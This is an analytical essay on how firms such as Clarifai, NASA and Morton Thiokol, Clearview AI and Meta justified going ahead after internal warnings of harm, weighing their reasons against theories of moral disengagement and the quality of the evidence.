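# How technology firms have justified going ahead after internal warnings of risk

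## What an internal warning is and how the reasons for overruling it come to light

Engineers, researchers and advisers often see a new technology's test results and early failures before customers or regulators do, and some of them warn their managers that the product could hurt someone. The managers can stop, change the product or carry on. When they carry on, they usually give a reason, and much the same reasons turn up in industries that otherwise have little in common.

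In 2017 Clarifai, a New York start-up that makes image-recognition software, joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by applying computer vision to drones in the campaign against ISIS. In January 2019 an employee, Liz O'Sullivan, wrote to the founder and chief executive, Matt Zeiler, on behalf of a group of colleagues. Maldonado (2019) reported in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* that she asked whether the technology would go into weapons and urged Zeiler to commit to a set of ethical measures. About a week later Zeiler told a staff meeting that it would probably be used in autonomous weapons. KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* gives his reasons: countries like China were already doing it, the software would help save American soldiers, and more accurate weapons would kill fewer civilians. O'Sullivan resigned the day after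 the meeting, and Clarifai stayed on the project.

### Definitions and three questions

An internal warning is a statement by a firm's own staff, contractors or advisers, made to someone able to act on it, that a product or practice could do serious harm. O'Sullivan's letter counts, although much of it was questions, because it raised the possibility that people would be hurt and went to the man who could end the contract. A worry that an engineer shares only with friends does not count, and neither does a campaign by outsiders.

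A justification is any reason a firm gives for going ahead. The word is neutral, since some justifications are good and some warnings are mistaken. A rationalization is a justification that does not depend on the evidence, so no finding would have changed the decision. This definition is stricter than the everyday one, an excuse invented afterwards, because applying it requires some knowledge of what the decision-maker would have done if the facts had been different.

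Three questions help to sort one from the other:

1. Did the firm state the reason before it took the decision?
2. Does the reason answer the specific warning?
3. Would any finding have changed the outcome?

For Clarifai, the answer to the first question is mixed. Zeiler set out the life-saving argument in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), seven months before O'Sullivan's letter but roughly a year after the firm took the work. He may have held the same view in 2017, but outsiders can't tell. The firm also had a commercial motive. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* quoted Zeiler calling the contract a tryout with the Defense Department, and people familiar with the project said it was much larger than any of Clarifai's commercial deals.

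On the second question, Zeiler did better than many executives because he conceded the outcome O'Sullivan feared. But in her letter, quoted in UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI*, she asked whether a private company could even know if its software would end up on drones able to kill "without a human in the loop". Accuracy affects how many people die by mistake but doesn't settle who should approve the killing, and the point about China could excuse almost any weapon.

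As for the third, Zeiler promised to keep evaluating the firm's role in all its projects but did not say what result would make the firm withdraw. This is not enough evidence to call his reasons rationalizations.

### Three accounts of how people override warnings

The sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, tried to explain why teenagers break rules they believe in. They argued that most delinquents share the values of law-abiding people and often feel guilt, so they need some way to deflect disapproval, including their own. Criminal law accepts defences such as necessity and self-defence. On this theory, delinquents extend the idea of a defence, in five ways, to cases where neither the law nor society at large would accept it.

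In denial of responsibility, people blame their actions on something outside themselves. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement* gives a corporate version: "Silly environmental regulations forced us to hide our violations". Denial of injury is the claim that nobody was harmed, and Stanford News cites the tobacco industry's denials about its products as an example. In denial of the victim, people either say the injured party deserved it or forget the victim because they are so distant and abstract. Zeiler came close to the second form when he remarked that the target might often be a bridge, or a weapons cache with no one around. Condemnation of the condemners shifts attention to the critic's motives, as when a manager attributes a safety complaint to a grudge. In the appeal to higher loyalties, people put the claims of their own group above a rule. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president,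 gave a nearly pure example in a 2016 memo that Santa Clara University's *We Connect People* reproduces in part. He wrote that Facebook connects people, and that for this reason "all the work we do in growth is justified".

Sykes and Matza held that these justifications can come before the act and make it possible, whereas earlier writers had mostly treated them as excuses made afterward. A company's reason may therefore be an excuse even if it was recorded before the company acted, so the first of the three questions cannot settle a case alone. Sykes and Matza also set aside whether an excuse was true, because they were interested in its function. Some excuses are true, such as when an offender says nobody was hurt and nobody was. A company's reason isn't necessarily bad because it fits one of the five types, so someone still has to check it against the warning. The theory was also about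 young offenders, and Sykes and Matza themselves called the research behind it "scattered and fragmentary".

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed a related theory that applies more readily to organizations. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) starts from the observation that people normally restrain themselves because they anticipate self-reproach. He calls switching off this restraint moral disengagement and lists eight ways people do it. Three recast the conduct: moral justification, euphemistic labelling, and comparison with something worse. Two blur who is responsible, by displacing responsibility onto an authority or diffusing it through a group. One plays down or disputes the consequences. The last two are dehumanizing the victims and blaming them.

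Much of this overlaps with Sykes and Matza. Bandura adds an account of how an organization's structure can relieve people of a sense of responsibility without anyone composing an excuse. Division of labour lets each person attend to a task that looks harmless, and superiors avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to act on. He warns investigators to expect "arrangements of non-responsibility" rather than an incriminating memo, so the absence of such a memo proves little.

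*Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) provides some corporate evidence for the theory. Researchers coded internal documents and public statements from the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silicosis-producing industries, and found that each industry had used all but one of the modes of disengagement. All four industries were doing serious harm, so the result does not show how often companies with safe products talk in the same way.

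The third account is *The Challenger Launch Decision*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. Cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and no shuttle had flown with its seals below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, disputed the engineers' reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior Thiokol executive, then told Robert Lund, the vice president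 for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation, and NASA launched. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed a flawed decision process. NASA had placed a formal constraint on further launches in July 1985, after seal damage on an earlier flight. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, and the senior officials who approved Challenger's flight knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Vaughan at first thought managers had knowingly broken rules. She told Times Higher Education that she then found in the archives that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

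Her explanation is the normalization of deviance, the process by which an organization comes to accept repeated warning signs because nothing has yet gone wrong. At NASA, engineers repeatedly found damage to a seal, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each review used the previous one as its baseline, so the standard fell over the years without anyone deciding to lower it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the shuttle's repeated safe returns made the fixes seem to work.

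In the other two theories, a person who neutralizes or disengages knows there is a rule and needs an excuse for breaking it, whereas in Vaughan's account people follow the rules as they now understand them and see nothing to excuse. The remedies also differ, because punishing dishonest managers would do little about a standard that honest managers had let weaken over time.

Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better than the last night, when Thiokol's engineers did recognize that they were going beyond their past experience. A contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that on that night's teleconference his side felt it had to show the opposite, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". By the third question, this falls short of rationalization, since Hardy would have accepted a firm no from Thiokol. But the engineers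 had no way to meet that standard of proof overnight.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Official inquiries usually give the fullest record, because investigators can question everyone involved and compare their recollections. These may conflict even when nobody is lying. After the first Challenger call that afternoon, one NASA manager, Judson Lovingood, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, while another, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Mulloy said that his best-known remark, asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch, was taken out of context and that he had been objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. An inquiry's facts and its interpretation should also be judged separately. Vaughan relied heavily on the commission's records but rejected its reading of them.

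Court exhibits are often authentic company documents with a date, an author and a list of recipients. They can establish that a warning reached a particular manager before a launch, which is often the point in dispute. But plaintiffs choose which documents to show, and they may leave out the email in which the same manager ordered a fix. The complaint that opens a lawsuit is weaker evidence, because it gives the plaintiff's version of events and many cases settle before a judge or jury decides whether the allegations are true.

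Something similar can happen outside court. In 2018 Amy Liu, a Clarifai employee on the Maven project, complained to the Defense Department that the firm had suffered a security breach. Clarifai replied that a bot had reached one isolated research server and had touched no data. Liu later declined an interview with Bloomberg, saying a settlement forbade it. No public ruling has established which account is correct.

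A leaked memo proves that someone wrote and circulated it, but not that the company acted on it. When Bosworth's memo became public in 2018, CBS News' *Facebook Executive Disavows His Memo Declaring Growth Justified, Whatever The Cost* (2018) reported his statement that he did not agree with it and had written it to provoke debate. It also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it. Both men had an obvious interest in saying so, though both may have been telling the truth. Better evidence would be a record of what Facebook's managers did when growth and safety conflicted.

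Firms' own post-mortems and public statements are good evidence of the reason a firm wants people to accept. They are most credible where the firm admits something damaging. In its post about Maven, Clarifai made the modest admission that two employees had asked to leave the project, and claimed that everyone on it knew the nature of the work. But three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler had not fully explained the project at first, and an anonymous worker on it told NPR, in a report republished by KQED, that many colleagues were not entirely clear about its purpose.

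Anonymous interviews can reveal what no document records, but readers cannot judge how much the speaker saw or whether they hold a grudge. Matching reports from different news outlets may not be independent confirmation, since two reporters may have talked to the same person. In Clarifai's case, the anonymous accounts cast doubt on the official one but don't establish what happened.

### Two biases in the record

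Warnings become public mostly when harm has followed. The shuttle flights launched under Mulloy's six waivers all came back, and no commission held hearings about them. If Challenger had also returned, few people would have heard of the teleconference. The Clarifai case is unusual in that it became public because an employee resigned and talked. Warnings that firms heeded, and warnings that proved wrong, leave much less of a public record, so famous cases cannot show how often internal warnings are false alarms.

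The other bias is hindsight, which makes a warning look clearer than it was. Boisjoly's fear about the seals was correct, but when NASA asked him that night to put numbers on it, he said "I couldn't quantify it". Someone on the line pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. He answered that the leak on the coldest flight had been much worse, which was true, though he had very few flights to compare. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, later told the commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed it, but by then he had heard a week of testimony about why the shuttle had exploded. A fair judgement of the managers has to start from the charts and arguments they had on January 27, including those that turned out to be misleading.

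## Face search: Clearview AI and Meta's NameTag

A face search engine takes a photograph of a stranger and looks for other pictures of the same person. It can do harm by giving the police the wrong name, but also by correctly identifying someone to a stalker. NASA and Thiokol agreed about what a disaster would be, whereas face search firms and their critics still disagree about whether a correct match harms anyone.

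### How a face search works

A program called a scraper visits public web pages, including social media profiles, and copies each photo along with the address of its page. Other software finds the faces in the photo, crops them and turns them to a standard position. A neural network then converts each face into a template, a list of typically a few hundred numbers.

Engineers train the network on many photos of each person, adjusting it until it produces similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. If f(x) is the template of photo x, the distance ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ measures how different the faces in photos x and y are. The software treats the faces as the same person's if the distance is below a threshold its makers choose.

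When a user submits a new photo, the network makes a template of it. The software compares this with the stored templates and returns the closest matches, with links to their pages. Those pages can reveal a person's name, relationships, politics and religion, as Judge Hamilton noted in the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *In re Clearview AI* (2026).

The number of false matches grows with the size of the collection. Software that confuses two different people once in a million comparisons would be excellent for checking a traveller against one passport, but a search through 30 billion faces would produce about 30,000 wrong matches. A stricter threshold, with one error in a billion, would reduce that to about 30 but miss more true matches. Clearview had roughly 30 billion photos by 2023 and claimed about 99 percent accuracy, but a detective can't work out from that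 figure alone how likely it is that the top result is the man in the video.

### Google and Facebook stopped, and Clearview went on

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference in 2011 that the company had built a face search tool and decided not to release it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped after looking at it. In early 2017, a Facebook engineer showed colleagues a baseball cap with a smartphone fixed to the brim. When he faced a man across the table, the phone said the man's name aloud.

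Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book about Clearview, told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that both companies had judged the ability to identify strangers too dangerous to release, although neither is known for protecting privacy. Their motives may have been mixed, since large, wealthy companies with many users have more to lose from a scandal than an unknown start-up. Facebook did release a tool that suggested the names of friends in photos, and it later paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over it.

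Clearview was a start-up whose co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, had made Facebook quizzes, phone games and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's heads before turning to face recognition. Hill told The Markup, in *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"*, that she had looked for a technical mastermind behind the company and never quite found one. The tools had become good and accessible enough for a small team to use. She concluded that Clearview's breakthrough was ethical, meaning that the company was willing to do what others would not.

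About six months before Hill exposed the company in January 2020, Clearview demonstrated its app to Democratic state attorneys general in a private box at a Rolling Stones concert. Hill reports that they found it creepy or weird but that none opened an investigation. She suspects that people who see such a tool often assume it already exists. Clearview could easily have taken their inaction for permission.

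No internal warning appears in Hill's interviews or in the Seventh Circuit's history of the litigation, though an objection in a small private company might have left no trace. As far as is known, Clearview went ahead despite outsiders' unease and its larger rivals' restraint, but not over protests from its own staff. The closest thing to an internal warning came from David Scalzo, an early investor, who raised the danger but dismissed it when the app was already in use. He told Hill for her 2020 exposé that laws must determine what is legal but that nobody can ban technology. "That might lead to a dystopian future or something, but you can't ban it," he said.

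### The good purpose and the unstoppable technology

Ton-That gave a fuller defence in a November 2023 statement to a US Senate forum (Ton-That, 2023, *AI Insight Forum*). He wrote that the product "only searches public information from the internet" and that investigators use it after a crime, not on live video. He cited a Homeland Security operation that had identified 311 missing and exploited children in three weeks. He also described a Florida man who faced 15 years in jail until his public defender used Clearview to find a witness.

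These are serious benefits. Hill, who has spent years criticizing the company, described another case to The Markup. Investigators had images of a child being abused but could not identify the child or the suspected abuser. A search on the suspect's face led Homeland Security to a man in Las Vegas whose Facebook account had photos of the child.

According to Hill, Clearview's founders first approached hotels, property companies and billionaires. They met the New York police through a security executive who had once worked for the force and was vetting the app for a property firm. On the first of the three questions, then, child protection is a reason that came after the decision. It can't explain why the founders built the tool, although it may well explain why they and their customers want to keep it.

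The goal of identifying abused children also doesn't justify everything Clearview did. The company could have limited the tool to a few trained investigators and kept a record of every search. Instead, officers could get a free trial by entering an email address, and by Hill's account nobody vetted them or tested the app's accuracy first. Clearview's customers once included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. It now serves only government agencies and their contractors, and in 2022 it settled a lawsuit from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) by accepting a permanent ban on giving private parties access except as Illinois law allows.

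Ton-That conceded to the senators that many people had been concerned, "and rightly so", about police misuse, bias, inaccuracy and the loss of privacy. He said that a federal laboratory had since tested the algorithm and that officers must now enter a case number and a reason before each search. These measures address part of the warning, but the laboratory test came years after police had begun using the app in real cases. A better algorithm also cannot stop an officer from treating a resemblance as proof. In 2023 Hill said that everyone then known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face match, by any vendor's software, was Black.

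He also compared Clearview to the printing press and the Kodak camera, which frightened people before they became ordinary. But people got used to cameras partly because legislators limited what others could do with the pictures. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to help a young woman whose portrait a flour company had put on its posters, and the next year the state banned the commercial use of a person's picture without consent. More than a century later, New Yorkers sued Clearview under the civil rights code that contains this ban.

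Scalzo may have been right that somebody would build face search. Hill thinks someone else probably would have, and PimEyes, a commercial face search site, does something similar. But his claim that nobody can ban technology is much stronger, and a law can restrain a technology without abolishing it. Madison Square Garden's owner uses face recognition at its New York venues to turn away lawyers whose firms are suing it, but not at its Chicago theatre, because Illinois requires consent. Most American surveillance cameras don't record conversations, which Hill credits to the wiretapping law. Clearview also chose to go first, even if a rival would have followed, as AI labs argue about their own models.

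### What "already public" leaves out

A hypothetical nurse, Maria, appears in four public photographs online. The first, on her hospital's staff page, gives her name. The second, on a running club's page, shows her without a name at the club's Tuesday meeting place. The third is an uncaptioned picture of a picnic, posted by her church, and the fourth is a crowd scene from a protest, uploaded by a stranger.

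A man who photographs Maria on a bus has only her face, so he can't look her up with an ordinary text search, which needs a name. Someone who already knows her name will find the staff page but not the other three. Looking through 30 billion photos on the web himself, at one per second without sleep, would take the man about 950 years. A face index returns all four pages in moments, and he learns her name, her employer, her religion, a cause she supports and where she will be on Tuesday evening.

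No single page contained that profile, and Maria never published it. Her face template works like a column shared by several database tables, which lets a computer join rows that have nothing else in common. Saying the photographs were already public is accurate, but it doesn't address a warning about the profile. Maria could have asked the church to take down its picture if she had foreseen the index, but no such index was available to the public when most people put their faces online.

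The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1989, in a case about a request for the FBI's criminal-history files. It held that, for privacy purposes, records scattered across courthouses and police stations differ greatly from a computerized summary in one place. The case shows that the objection is older than face recognition, but it concerned a freedom-of-information law, so it doesn't settle what a private company may compile.

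Clearview's success stories support the objection, because the index could not have found the man in Las Vegas if it added nothing to what anyone could already see. The company has to play down the index's new power when it discusses privacy, even though it has to emphasize that power to the police.

Clearview can reasonably compare itself to Google, as it did when it advertised itself to police as a Google for faces. Google also gathers scattered pages into a profile of people who never agreed to it, and few people think a search engine should need permission from everyone whose name is on the web. YouTube rejected the comparison in 2020, when it demanded that Clearview stop scraping its videos. It argued that websites can opt out of Google's results, whereas Clearview had collected people's images secretly and against the sites' rules. This is a good argument about the websites' rights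 but a weaker one about Maria's, since her church decides whether Google may list its page. The more important difference for her is that strangers on the bus can see her face but not her name, and she can't change her face.

Clearview also hired Floyd Abrams, who had represented The New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case, and argued in its defense that the First Amendment protects its right to collect public information and pass it on. The argument has some force. A reporter is allowed to recognize a senator in a public photograph and report who it is, and a broad ban on analysing such pictures might stop journalists from identifying rioters or war criminals.

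Hill told Hendrix that, as of September 2023, the argument had not persuaded a judge to dismiss any of the cases. In the ACLU's suit, an Illinois judge accepted in 2021 that making templates has some First Amendment protection, but held that the state could still require consent because it was regulating the extraction of biometric data and left Clearview free to view and republish the photographs. The case settled before a trial or an appeal could test that reasoning.

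### What regulators and courts have decided

Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that Clearview had acted illegally by not getting people's consent, according to Hill. Several fined the company, but she said in 2023 that it had paid none of the fines. Clearview stopped doing business in Europe, but the regulators had not managed to get their citizens removed from the database.

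American courts have not gone as far. After Hill's exposé, people across the country brought suits that judges combined into one class action, and in March 2025 a district court approved a settlement. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the class would have received the value of a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. Members in Illinois would have received ten shares each, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The deal put no new limits on Clearview's business. Biometric Update, in *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*, counted 23 state attorneys general among the deal's opponents. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the settlement effectively required the class to endorse the conduct it was suing over.

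On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval on procedural grounds, because nobody had separately represented the people who were to get one share. On the substance, Hamilton was fairly favorable to Clearview. He wrote that a settlement could be fair without an injunction, that the plaintiffs did not allege hacking or deception, and that the objectors had identified no statute that the company's current practices clearly violate. He left the balance between solving crimes and over-surveillance to legislators. The court did not decide whether a company may use public photos in this way.

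The British case has not reached that question either. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*, described the next appeal as a dispute about the territorial scope of British and EU data protection law.

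The Court of Appeal heard the case on October 19–21, 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview monitors the behaviour of people in Britain, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign governments takes that work outside the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). A charity that intervened against the company, Privacy International, argues that only states, not their private suppliers, can claim immunity. Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and warns that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The court does not appear to have published a judgment by early December 2026.

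### Meta's NameTag

In 2021 Facebook, which became Meta that year, shut down its photo-tagging system and promised to delete more than a billion face templates. It also considered adding face recognition to its first Ray-Ban smart glasses but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns. By early 2025 it was working on the idea again, under the internal name NameTag.

In a planning document from May 2025, Meta's Reality Labs, the division that makes its smart glasses, acknowledged "safety and privacy risks". "We will launch during a dynamic political environment", the division wrote, when civil society groups likely to attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns". The New York Times obtained the document, and Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026) reprints the newspaper's account.

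This comes closer to an internal warning than anything known about Clearview, because Meta's own staff put the risk in writing to colleagues who were planning the release. The passage about timing doesn't address that risk, since a stranger whom a wearer identifies outside a clinic is in the same danger whether or not the ACLU is busy with something else. The document shows what some people in Reality Labs proposed, but not that Mark Zuckerberg approved the reasoning.

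Under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Meta must review new products for privacy risks. In January 2025 it gave its privacy teams less influence over releases and limited how long a review could take. Some reviewers asked whether Meta would still be complying with the settlement. Andie Millan, a director of risk review in Reality Labs, told them that the changes would "push the bounds" of the agreement and added, "Mark wants to push on it a little bit." The exchange was not specifically about NameTag, but that product, which Meta itself considered risky, would have had to go through the weakened reviews.

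According to the same document, Meta planned to offer NameTag first to people attending a conference for the blind, but it did not do so in 2025. Blind people have a real need for such a product, though Meta may also have wanted sympathetic first users for something controversial. Mike Buckley, who runs the accessibility company Be My Eyes, said he had talked with Meta about such glasses for a year and called them important and powerful for people with little or no sight. The president of the National Federation of the Blind knew of no specific plan but said he would support one.

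Whether helping blind people answers the warning depends on whose faces the glasses can recognize. A blind man who wants to know which of his friends have come into the room needs the glasses to recognize only people he knows, who could agree to be included. Meta was considering limiting recognition to a user's connections on its platforms, which would roughly meet that need. It was also considering including strangers with public accounts on a site such as Instagram, which would go well beyond it. Two people familiar with the plans said the feature would not identify just anyone. Three people involved also gave a commercial motive, saying Zuckerberg wanted to set the glasses apart from competitors' and make their AI assistant more useful.

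After the story appeared in February 2026, the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC and state authorities to block the plan (EPIC, 2026). In April, more than 70 organizations, including EPIC, demanded that Meta scrap it, warning that stalkers and abusers could use the technology. Meta replied that it was still thinking through its options. In a statement quoted in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*, the company said that competitors offered this type of product while it did not, and promised "a very thoughtful approach" before any release.

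But much of the software was already on people's phones. On June 4, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had been adding it since January to the glasses' app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. One model was designed to detect faces, another to crop them, and a third to turn them into templates for comparison with a collection stored on the phone, which Meta could update remotely. The app would have saved unrecognized faces in a folder marked "pending". Meta had not switched any of this on. Two outside researchers, one of them from a digital rights group that opposes such systems, reproduced key parts of the analysis.

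Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, had dismissed questions about how the system would work because "the feature does not exist", and Andrew Bosworth, by now Meta's chief technology officer, called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". Stone was right that no customer could use NameTag. But WIRED reported that Meta declined to answer ten questions before publication, including how long the app would keep data on people it didn't recognize. Meta also would not say whether the tool was for blind users. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reported that Stone later described the feature as exploratory.

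Meta's exploration had reached the prototype stage. Later in June, WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reported that a test version of the app had a licence to use software from Rank One Computing, which sells face recognition to the police and the military. The licence covered up to 10 million templates, far more than anyone's circle of friends would require, although such a limit is weak evidence of what Meta meant to build.

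In July Bosworth made the case for facial recognition that Meta had declined to make a month earlier. He told an interviewer that blind users most often asked to know who was in the room with them, and that they meant people they knew (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He said veterans with brain injuries had asked for something similar, and that nobody was asking for "a global central database of faces". If Meta builds only what he described, with the consent of the people in the collection, it will have addressed much of the warning, but he did not rule out the wider versions.

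Meta's retreat in 2021 shows that objections could change its decision at least once, so its reasons don't meet the definition of a rationalization. Its removal of the code in June is harder to interpret, because Meta would not explain the deletion or say whether it still intended to pursue NameTag. In September two parents and their children sued over the unreleased software, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. The following month, Dent (2026), in *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*, reported that US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey had asked how Meta was reducing the privacy risks of its glasses. According to Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026), they asked Meta to say before Thanksgiving whether it had conducted detailed human rights checks and safety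 testing.

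## Instagram: beauty filters and research on teenagers

Beauty filters alter faces in photos and videos. Many smooth the skin or add makeup, but some imitate the results of cosmetic surgery, and people at Meta argued over these in 2019 and 2020. Unlike NameTag, the filters reached the public. Senior staff also warned Zuckerberg about them in writing before he decided, and he later had to explain the decision under oath.

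### The filter decision

In 2019 Meta temporarily blocked filters that mimicked plastic surgery, after outsiders warned that such filters could harm young girls. *Massachusetts v. Meta*, a complaint the state filed in 2023, gives the fullest account of what happened next. It presents only the plaintiff's side but quotes internal emails at length, and Zuckerberg has since testified about the decision.

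In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, Meta's vice president of product design, asked senior managers, including Instagram head Adam Mosseri, to support a lasting ban on the filters. She cited mental health experts' concerns about the effect on vulnerable users, especially women and the young. Everyone who replied agreed until Andrew Bosworth, who had written the 2016 memo about growth, said he had mentioned the plan to Zuckerberg, who had questioned whether the filters did "real harm" and might want to review the policy first.

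Stewart sent a one-page summary of the academic research and the outside consultations. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, added that nearly 20 outside experts had agreed almost unanimously about the harm, and that the filters' users were overwhelmingly teenage girls. She also responded to the charge of paternalism before Zuckerberg made his decision. According to Good Morning America, she wrote, "We're talking about actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia". Body dysmorphia is a disorder in which people become preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Vishal Shah, Instagram's vice president of product, supported the ban even though he expected it to reduce use of the app.

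Staff arranged to meet Zuckerberg on April 2, 2020, and circulated a briefing paper. It reported that 21 independent experts were generally concerned about the filters, although lawyers at the 2026 trial put the number at 18. The paper warned of severe effects on people who used the most extreme filters and on people who saw the resulting pictures.

The meeting never took place. More than 30 states alleged in a separate suit that Zuckerberg cancelled it, according to *Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters* (Aarons and Mekelburg, 2023). On April 1 he rejected the ban by email and told staff to lift the temporary one. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" suggesting they were harmful.

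Stewart replied that she would support his decision but wanted to record her dissent: "I don't think it's the right call given the risks". Hughes (2026) reported that, in emails shown to a Tennessee jury in August 2026, several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg about them.

Zuckerberg let users apply surgery-style filters again, but under the new policy Meta would not make or recommend them. This probably reduced the number of teenagers who came across them, though it is unclear by how much. When the states' allegations became public in 2023, Meta said it banned filters that directly promoted cosmetic surgery. Massachusetts alleged that filters mimicking the effects of surgery were still available that October. Both statements could be true, since a filter can mimic those effects without promoting surgery.

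### Zuckerberg's reasons

Zuckerberg defended the decision before a Los Angeles jury on February 18, 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., said that Instagram's filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia. Zuckerberg testified that the evidence of harm "wasn't clear enough" to justify restricting how people expressed themselves (RTÉ, *Meta, Google found liable in social media addiction trial*). Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* that Zuckerberg considered a complete ban overly "paternalistic". Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, pointed out that all 18 experts Meta consulted had raised concerns (Education Week, *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial*, 2026).

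He did not invent these reasons for the trial. His April 2020 email already mentioned demand and the lack of data, and Newton was arguing against paternalism before that email. But some of the reasons are much better than others.

Demand is the weakest of these justifications. The experts were worried because the filters appealed to teenage girls, so evidence that many people wanted the filters made the warning more serious.

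Paternalism is a better objection, at least for adults. A woman who likes how she looks with fuller lips can reasonably say that her choice is none of Meta's business, and plenty of legitimate expression makes someone feel worse. But Instagram accepts users from the age of 13, and few people think children should have every freedom that adults have. The objection also doesn't apply to the people looking at the pictures. They did not choose the filter and may not know that anyone used one, so protecting them isn't paternalistic.

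Meta could have lifted the ban on beauty filters for adults and kept it for minors. That rule would have missed children who lied about their age, and Kaley joined Instagram before she was 13. But it would have answered most of the objection that the ban was paternalistic, and Meta accepted a similar rule in 2026.

The evidence partly supports Zuckerberg's claim that there was "no data". He overstated it, because Stewart had supplied a summary of research. But expert concern is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Massachusetts cites no experiment that isolated the effect of surgery filters on the girls who use them. It would be demanding, but not absurd, for an executive to require such an experiment before acting.

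The trouble with Zuckerberg's decision to lift the ban on the filters is that it left the burden of proof with the people urging caution, much as Thiokol's engineers had found themselves having to prove that the booster would fail. Keeping the ban for another year while researchers ran an experiment would have deprived people of some amusement. The emails quoted by Massachusetts don't show him ordering a study or naming a result that would change his mind.

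Meta did have experimental data on another feature, the public count of a post's likes. In a test called Project Daisy, it hid the counts from some users. The state alleges that this produced a statistically significant reduction in negative social comparison, in which people compare themselves with others and feel worse, and that researchers recommended the change in October 2020. Meta instead made hiding the counts optional. According to an internal document from August 2021, under 1 percent of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, whereas 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

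Meta said publicly that Daisy had been less effective than it hoped. Massachusetts attributes the decision to lost revenue and lost time on the app. Meta may have been sincerely disappointed, since a change can be statistically significant but small. But if the state has quoted the research fairly, better data might not have led Meta to keep the filter ban.

This is not enough to show that Zuckerberg's reasons were rationalizations. The warning changed what Meta made and recommended. Massachusetts also alleges that Meta kept the filters to avoid reducing the time people spent on the app, but its best evidence is a remark about usage by Shah, who was arguing for the ban.

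### Project Mercury

The same year, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of how people fare when they stop using Meta's products. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the results, citing a filing by lawyers for American school districts. After a week without Facebook, participants said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that they compared themselves with others less. The lawyers allege that Meta then stopped the work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

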